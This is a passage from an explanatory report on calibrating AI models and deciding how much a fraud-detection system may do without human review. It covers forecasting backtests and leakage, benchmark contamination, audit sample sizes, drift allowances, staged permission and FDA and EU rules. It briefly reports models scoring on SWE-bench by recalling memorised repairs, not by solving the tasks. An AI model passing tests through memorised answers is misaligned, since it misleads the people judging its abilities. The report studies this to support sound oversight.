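The English figures have margins of error of two to six percentage points. Solving the problem first usually improved the estimate, but it made Claude's calibration much worse on logic puzzles. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can create false certainty. However, the study limited each output to 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short, so the figures for mathematics and logic may not reflect ordinary use.

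Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4 and raised Claude's error on trivia by about five points, but local knowledge was a much bigger problem. The training cutoff can't explain this, because the events happened before it. The more likely cause is that few documents describe them. But the local questions also differed in other ways, such as partial credit from human graders, so according to Kale the gap can't be attributed to locality alone.

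Recalibration would help little with the local questions, because the models' confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence after solving was 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude. Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Those containing invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before solving and 76% after, so a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to staff would miss many of them.

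### Events after the cutoff

Forecasting is a natural way to test how well a model performs as its training data age. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly adds new questions about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) evaluated five leading models using only questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, then compared the model's Brier score with that of a crowd of human forecasters.

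Four of the five models did worse, relative to the crowd, on the later half of the questions. The largest gap in Brier score was 0.061, which is substantial given that forecasting 50% for every question scores 0.25. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, meaning that a model knows more about the months just before its cutoff and that this knowledge becomes outdated. But the gaps shrank sharply when they compared all five models over the same period, so the mix of questions in each half may account for some of the difference. Brier scores also don't show how much of the decline was a loss of calibration.

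### Why tests on past events mislead

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often run backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. Backtests are prone to the same leaks that random splits cause in other models, and to some that are specific to language models.

The model may have read about the outcome during training. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from before that date. Even a vague memory can inflate the score considerably. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that did happen is 0.40, which has a squared error of 0.36. A model that half remembers the outcome moves halfway to the truth, to 0.70, and its squared error falls to 0.09. Half the memory brings 75% of the benefit of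 knowing the answer. In general, if a memory moves the forecast a share w of the way to the outcome, Zhang and Stadie show that it removes this share of the error:

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

Search results also leak later information, even when limited to pages from before a given date. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

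The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for this sort of reason. In a third dataset, which a language model had written from news reports, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

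A common check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff. The four models above would fail this check, although they can't have memorised any of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from recency, however many questions there are. They suggest looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since the effect of recency should change gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. This test found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the common check. However, a small jump doesn't rule out leakage, because some outcomes are practically certain before they are official.

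Forecasting startups depend on backtests. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how they give their systems snapshots of past data, change the instructions and run the same questions again. A snapshot limits what the system can look up, but the model may already have learned the outcomes in training. Backtests avoid this problem only for events after the model's release, and even then, repeated tuning on the same events can lead to overfitting.

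### Tests on questions that are still open

Paleka and colleagues call forecasts on unresolved questions the gold standard, because an outcome that doesn't exist yet can't leak. The tester records each forecast, waits for the event and then scores it. The labels therefore arrive late. For example, a system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only 50 days after submission. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term ones. Good Judgment is the company of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, so it has an interest in how models compare with them. Still, the limitation applies to any test that has to wait for its labels.

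AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on these tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier.

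Parity is less certain than these results suggest. ForecastBench last collected superforecasts in 2024, so its comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for questions that the superforecasters never saw. In the Metaculus test, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

A good score also does not show whether a system is calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster has an ECE of about one percentage point but a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. A team that wants to use such a system's probabilities should therefore check their calibration by grouping the system's past forecasts into bands, as for the fraud model.

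A test of how well a language model forecasts events after its training data end will need more questions than the usual sample-size formulas give, because many outcomes depend on the same few events. If 100 questions about American policy in 2025 all depend on the 2024 election, a system that treats one result as certain will do very well or very badly on all of them. When many systems compete, the winner may be one that guessed the election result correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

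### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

Cassi AI's system uses retrieval instead of relying on its models' memory. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current documents, filters them for relevance and date, and combines the forecasts of several models. Retrieval makes up for the most obvious consequence of a cutoff, the lack of information about later events in the weights. For example, a model given a recent announcement can correctly name a minister appointed after its cutoff.

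Retrieval doesn't calibrate a model's confidence. Suppose a search finds a useful document for 70% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. For the other 30%, it relies on memory and is right 45% of the time. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so a model that always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is far too confident when the search fails. If the share of failed searches rises to 50%, its accuracy falls to 70% while its stated confidence remains 80%. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for answers with and without a supporting document.

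Even a perfect search engine would leave some gaps. It can retrieve little about a local event if almost nobody has written about it. The model's weights also influence which searches it runs and how it interprets the results. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model with newer knowledge will forecast better on questions that depend on recent trends, even without searching for that knowledge.

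Retrieval can also make a system look more capable than it is. A system that finds the current odds on a prediction market can match the crowd by copying them. That is sensible for a public question, but most of a company's own questions have no market. Many of those are also conditional, such as whether fraud would fall if the company blocked more payments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Nobody has yet shown that their success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

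### Tests that wear out or run short

A fixed test also becomes outdated, even if the model doesn't change. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of the fault, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. They judged 82 of them (59.4%) seriously flawed, mostly because the tests rejected correct repairs or checked for things that the description didn't mention.

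If no model could pass those 82 tasks without prior knowledge of them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the test could hardly measure further progress. It was also contaminated, since GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's later release notes.

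Contamination distorts calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to 40 of 100 test tasks and can solve half of the rest. It gets 70 right, so a team that fits the model's confidence to this test will set it at 70%, even though the model solves only half of new tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but soon withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. The best score on the test's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete repairs.

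Other tests have too few hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model completes three of five tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The estimate for such a model therefore depends mainly on the shape of the curve fitted to shorter tasks.

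Even a well-measured horizon is a poor guide to success on a particular task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% average did not describe most individual tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to score automatically, unlike most real work, and models do worse on messier tasks.

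METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. People have to assess such work, so collecting enough labels to measure a success rate takes far longer than for tasks a program can score.

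## Deciding how much the system may do without review

Scarce labels do more than make a system hard to measure. They also limit how many decisions it should take before anyone checks them.

### When acting alone is cheaper than review

Suppose a missed fraud costs the payment company €500 and a review by staff costs €10. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, approving it without review loses €500p on average. That is cheaper than a review when

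$$500p < 10, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 0.02$$

In general, a system should act alone only when the probability of an error times its cost is below the cost of review. If a review costs €10 and blocking an honest payment costs €200 in lost business, the model should block a payment alone only when 200(1 − p) < 10, where p is the probability of fraud. This means p must be above 0.95. Staff review the payments that the model should neither approve nor block alone.

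C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of each limit the probability falls. Errors therefore matter here near 0.02 and 0.95, where they can move a payment across a limit. An error that turns 0.30 into 0.40 changes nothing, because staff review the payment either way.

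The limit depends on the costs. If staff catch only 80% of the frauds they review, a review prevents less loss, and the limit rises to 2.5%. If a missed fraud costs the full amount of the payment, the limit is 20% for a €50 payment and 0.2% for a €5,000 one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studied three public collections of transactions with simulated audits. In one of them, fraud's share of the money approved automatically was 3.17 times its share of the payments approved automatically, so a system can stay within a limit on the number of errors and still allow large losses.

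Good calibration alone doesn't justify letting a model act without review. Model B from the first section is perfectly calibrated, but its lowest score is 0.05, which is above the 2% limit, so it can't approve any payments without review. To do so, it would need to separate safe payments from risky ones much better.

Poor calibration can remove autonomy that the scores seem to justify. If scores near the limit may be three percentage points too low, a stated risk of 1% could be an actual risk of 4%. For 10,000 such payments:

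| Actual fraud rate | Loss if approved without review | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| 4% | €200,000 | €100,000 |

The team should add the largest plausible calibration error to the score before comparing it with the limit. If that error is three points, even a score of zero could mean a 3% risk, so no score can meet a limit below 3%.

Some payments can be worth reviewing even when the average risk is acceptable. Suppose the model approves 900 payments with a 0.5% risk of fraud and 100 with a 10% risk. The average is 1.45%, below the limit, but reviewing the riskier 100 would cost €1,000 and prevent about €5,000 of fraud.

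### Selective prediction and deferral

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is confident about and declines the rest. Researchers often call the share of cases it answers "coverage", but in this report that word applies only to prediction sets.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such models with a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. Model B always answers "honest", which is right for 900 of 1,000 payments. If it answers only for the 800 payments scored at 0.05, it makes 40 errors, whereas it would make none if a perfect ranking chose the 800.

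Recalibration rarely brings a model closer to the perfect ranking because it seldom changes the order of the cases. But if the company sets a limit on risk instead of a fixed number of reviews, calibration determines how many payments the system approves without review. With a limit of 7%, model B would approve 800 payments, while model C, which scores the same payments at 10%, would approve none.

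A team can use labelled cases to set the confidence limit so that the error rate among accepted cases is below a target with a stated probability. Gogulapati (2026) did this for an image classifier in *ShiftGuard*, comparing five measures of confidence with a 5% target. With 1,000 labelled images, the best measure accepted 85% of test images and was wrong on 2% of those. With 250, two of the five measures could not meet the target at any limit. Part of the reason is that Gogulapati examined 315 rules and corrected for the chance that one would pass by luck, so even a rule that made no errors needed at least 171 accepted images to pass.

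*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies a similar method to answers from AI systems. Experts check a batch of pilot answers, and the organisation adopts the rule that releases the most answers while meeting its error limit.

These guarantees require new cases to resemble the labelled ones. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) observe in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most earlier methods made this assumption. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it fails in *SHIFT-JEV*. They used two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news report. They set each confidence limit on labelled data so that at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong, then changed the tasks, the mix of answers or the list of options.

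| Model and measure of confidence | Questions answered | Answers wrong | Tests above the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, highest probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Smaller, learned score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Larger, highest probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Larger, learned score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The learned score also used the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. It clearly helped the smaller model, but not enough to make its confidence safe to rely on for every task. On two unfamiliar tasks, even the most confident 5% of that model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the full system declined to answer only about 40% of the questions. The 27 tests reuse the same questions with three trained versions of each model, so they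 are not 27 independent results.

The full system never exceeded the tighter 5% target, but it was mostly useless at that setting because it answered none of the changed questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) proposes that a model abstain when its confidence may be wrong, and reports that this works well under shift. The method can help with unfamiliar inputs, but not with a thief's purchase that looks like an ordinary one. In the earlier grocery example, thieves raised the fraud rate to 18% among purchases scored at 0.02. A company that approved every purchase scored at 0.02 or below would lose €550,000 on the 1,100 frauds, and staff would never see them because the model would not flag them as uncertain.

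Deferral goes further than declining a case, because the system also estimates how likely a person is to be right and sends the case to whoever should do better. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) assigned fraud cases to teams of nine simulated analysts with limited time and reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The 50 analysts in a related dataset, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023), are also simulated, because no public dataset of this kind existed for fraud.

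Human reviewers' accuracy can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tires during a shift of more than ten hours and recovers for a while after lunch. Its method lets the person's accuracy vary but assumes that the task stays the same. In a fraud wave, the task and the reviewers' accuracy may change at once. If staff can review 200 payments and the model suddenly defers 400, they must skip half or spend half as long on each.

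### How much autonomy audited cases can support

To give a model autonomy, the company needs evidence about its error rate when it acts alone. Suppose auditors check n independent decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in n independent reviewed cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this "rule of three" to plan tests of AI agents that run computer networks.

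Say the company audits 100 automatic decisions a month and conditions stay the same for a year. It then has 1,200 cases, and a perfect record supports an error rate below 0.25%. A standard of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases, or 30 months, by which time conditions have changed. Any errors make this worse:

| Errors found | Upper limit after 1,200 cases | Cases needed to show 0.1% | Months at 100 a month |
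|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.40% | 4,740 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.52% | 6,290 | 63 |

Even a system with a true error rate of 0.02%, a fifth of what the standard allows, would have a 45% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases.

The 0.25% is also optimistic because it relies on a full year of evidence, which the company won't have until the year is over. If it wants to use the model for the second half of the year and labels take two months, it will have only the 400 cases from the first four months, which support 0.75%. The company could get more evidence by auditing 750 decisions a month, which would provide 3,000 labels in the first four months. At €10 per audit, this would cost €7,500 a month.

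Related cases, like the gang's payments discussed earlier, count for less. If 1,200 audits carry only as much information as 240 independent ones, they only support the claim that the error rate is below 1.25%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more failure-free tests can lower an assessor's confidence in a reliability claim if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. A very long clean record could also occur because each test merely repeats the last one.

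Deng adds an allowance for change while the evidence ages. Let U be the upper limit from the audits, L the most that risk could rise in a month and g the average age of the labels in months. The model may act alone only if

$$U + Lg \le \text{risk limit}$$

With the 2% limit and no drift, 149 audits without an error are enough. If the risk could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month and the audits cover a year with a two-month delay, the labels are 7.5 months old on average. Drift could then use up 0.75 points of the limit, so the company needs 239 audits without an error. If the risk could rise by 0.27 points a month, drift could use up the entire limit, and no number of audits spread over that year is enough. A shorter window helps, as in the earlier calculation of how far back to look.

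Deng also proves that some limit on drift is unavoidable. Without one, the same audit record fits a current error rate of zero and one of 100%. In simulated use on an online-payment dataset, with a 2% limit, the share of decisions that the model could take alone fell steeply as the allowance grew:

| Allowed rise in risk per day | Decisions automated |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| 0.02 points | 53.0% |
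| 0.05 points | 5.4% |
| 0.10 points | 0% |

The audits can't show which row applies, so someone has to justify the allowance for drift from past changes or knowledge of the business. Setting it too low is dangerous. In Deng's stress tests, ignoring drift led to approval of an unsafe system in up to 99.96% of trials, and allowing for half of it did so in up to 61%, compared with at most 4% with the correct allowance. Setting the allowance 50% too high was safe but cut the chance of approving a good system from 29.5% to 1.2%.

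### Can the company get round this limit?

Simulation can supply millions of cases, but like the stress tests described earlier, it covers only the kinds of fraud that someone has thought to include. Success in simulation is therefore weak evidence for letting the system act without review. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly argues that certificates of risk for AI agents hold only under assumptions that the audits don't test.

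Evidence from a similar system or setting is useful, but it counts for less than evidence from the setting where the system will be used. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far safe driving in one setting supports claims about an autonomous vehicle in another. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the old setting and 9% of the new one, and 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting count as much as about 120 in the new one. The benefit also levels off. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to only about 90%. A payment company that expands abroad can use its domestic record as evidence, but that record may be less relevant if thieves in the new country use different methods.

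The company can instead reduce the cost of errors by choosing actions it can undo. If it holds each payout for a few days and recovers 80% of the money in fraudulent cases, a missed fraud costs €100 instead of €500. The limit then rises from 2% to 10%, and a small audit can provide enough evidence to support it. This is the strongest of the replies because it reduces the evidence the company needs instead of assuming the company has more. But it works only if someone discovers the error while the company can still undo the action, so a three-day hold achieves little if the cardholder notices the theft after two months.

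Human fallback usually covers only the cases the model hands over, whereas the 0.25% is the fraud rate among the payments it approves itself. Staff could also quickly check approved payments before the money leaves. If they caught 80% of the frauds the model missed, the rate would fall from 0.25% to 0.05%, which meets the 0.1% standard. The company can test whether staff catch that many by planting known frauds among the payments. Catching 45 of 50 would support a catch rate of at least about 80% with 95% confidence. However, planted frauds use old methods, and staff who meet a real fraud only once in 400 payments may stop looking carefully.

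### How people's trust follows a changing system

*Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems* (Desai et al., 2012) tested how people respond when a system becomes less reliable. Participants steered a robot through difficult courses with the help of an autonomous mode, which became unreliable at different points in different runs. The drops in reliability affected how much people trusted the robot and when they switched modes, but their trust depended more strongly on their own actions than on the robot's performance. A 2013 follow-up by Desai and colleagues measured trust during each run and found that it was slow to change. Questionnaires given only at the end did not show the trust people had lost through early failures.

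*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured how trust recovered after a robot failed. People worked with the robot on two construction tasks, and in each it succeeded, then failed, then apologised with a sad face.

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering material | 76.5 | About 57 | 65.6 | 44% |
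| Second task | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Trust in the robot started at 65.3 and ended at 61.0. The robot's first success raised trust by 11 points, while each failure lowered it by about 20. An apology is different evidence from a long run of good performance, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would regain trust in a system that had actually improved.

In a position paper, *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues review research with similar results. People react more to failures than to successes, and their trust can lag well behind a change in reliability. But most of the studies used systems whose reliability stayed constant, so there is little evidence about changing systems.

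People who adjust their trust slowly can rely on a system too much or too little. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that people often begin by assuming that automation is perfect and so rely on it too much. In a study it cites, one pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off. The fraud team is more at risk of relying on its model too much. The robot's failures were visible at once, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a payment learns of it two months later, if ever. Staff therefore have little reason to trust the model less during a fraud wave, and may still distrust it after the team has repaired it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that people with little feedback use rules of thumb that produce both too much and too little reliance.

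*Engaging with AI* (2025) found in an experiment that showing people the model's confidence made them follow the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This benefit depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and the shifted tests above show that it may not be. Showing high confidence would then probably make people rely more on wrong advice. Asking staff to decide before they see the model's recommendation doesn't depend on the model's calibration, and Marusich and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of measure led to better decisions.

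### Permission in stages

Aircraft regulators face an extreme shortage of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. It argues that certification needs to justify confidence only in an initial period, such as the first six months with a small fleet. Experience from that period then provides evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same approach for self-driving vehicles under the name "confidence bootstrapping".

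A simple formula shows why the steps should be small. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n decisions without an error, the probability that the next m are also free of errors is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 1,200 decisions without an error, the estimated chance of no errors is 92% over the next 100 decisions and 50% over the next 1,200. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. That is reasonable for a model of how air or metal behaves, but thieves may change their methods, so a fraud model's permission to act without review also needs an expiry date.

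The payment company could proceed as follows:

1. The model scores payments while staff make every decision. The team runs a dated test with a gap as long as the label delay.
2. The model approves payments under €50 alone, and auditors check a random share of them.
3. The company raises the cap in steps. Each new range needs its own audits, because small payments say little about large ones.
4. The model blocks payments only after the company has let a random share of high-scoring payments through and seen the outcomes.

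At each stage, the team should choose the score limit on one set of cases and test it on another. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for AI agents on clinical tasks, with 375 cases held back for the test.

The expiry date follows from Deng's inequality. Suppose the company has four months of audits, 400 cases in all, with a two-month delay. Their average age is 3.5 months. With a 2% limit and an allowance of 0.1 points a month:

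| Errors in 400 audits | Upper limit now, before drift | Permission expires after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 9 months |
| 1 | 1.2% | About 4½ months |
| 2 | 1.6% | Less than a month |

If new audits are good enough, the company renews the permission. If the audits stop, it lapses without anyone having to prove harm. Expiry covers missing evidence, and the alarms described earlier cover evidence that something has gone wrong. The terms depend on the data situation:

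| Situation | Evidence to enter | Expiry | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, many labels (factory camera) | A random test large enough for the standard, such as 3,000 clean cases for 0.1% | A year, or any change of product, camera or lighting | An alarm shows the error rate above the limit |
| Stable, few labels (rare-disease clinic) | Pooled cases, and evidence that tests and referrals are unchanged; the model acts alone only where errors are cheap | A year, or any change in tests or referrals | One serious error occurs, since there are too few cases to dismiss it as chance |
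| Changing, prompt labels (flight delays) | Rolling tests in which even the worst period meets the limit | A few weeks, renewed from the latest labels | Recent loss exceeds the tolerance, or labels stop arriving |
| Changing, late or missing labels (payment fraud) | Recent random audits, a justified drift allowance, and actions that are reversible or capped in value | The date from Deng's inequality | Audits exceed the limit, labels slow down, or a new kind of fraud appears |

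A company needs to plan how it will handle decisions if it withdraws the system's permission to act without review. On one day in Deng's simulation, the upper limit on the model's error rate was 1.906%, based on 6,643 audits with 85 errors, just under the 2% allowed. The model approved 2,777 payments alone, and staff handled 798, including 308 audits of the model's own approvals. If the permission had lapsed, staff would have had to review all 3,267 payments, four times their usual work. A company without spare reviewers needs another fallback, such as simple rules or a lower cap on payments, or it will be tempted to ignore its own triggers for withdrawing permission.

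More auditing doesn't always let the system do more without review. On the same data, people had to look at 27% of payments when auditors sampled 5% of them, 23% when they sampled 10% and 38% when they sampled 30%. A middle rate can work best because too few audits delay the system's permission to act alone, while too many use up the staff time that automation was meant to save.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

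The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is a set of recommendations, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application.

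Like staged permission, these plans set the tests before anyone sees the results. A retrained model that fails its tests should not go into use. The main difference is that a plan covers changes to the device, while a model can also fail because the patients change. The law lets the FDA require notification if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but it sets no general deadline for the maker to show again that an unchanged model works.

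The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with changing data, through duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. An organisation using a system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Like the FDA, the Act lets a provider specify future changes in the original assessment so that those changes don't require a new one.

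The Act doesn't set an error rate or a number of audited cases. When an outside body certifies a system, the certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the system's type. That is far longer than the nine months that 400 clean audits could justify for the fraud model.

In late 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The payment company's model would be exempt from the high-risk duties even then, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.
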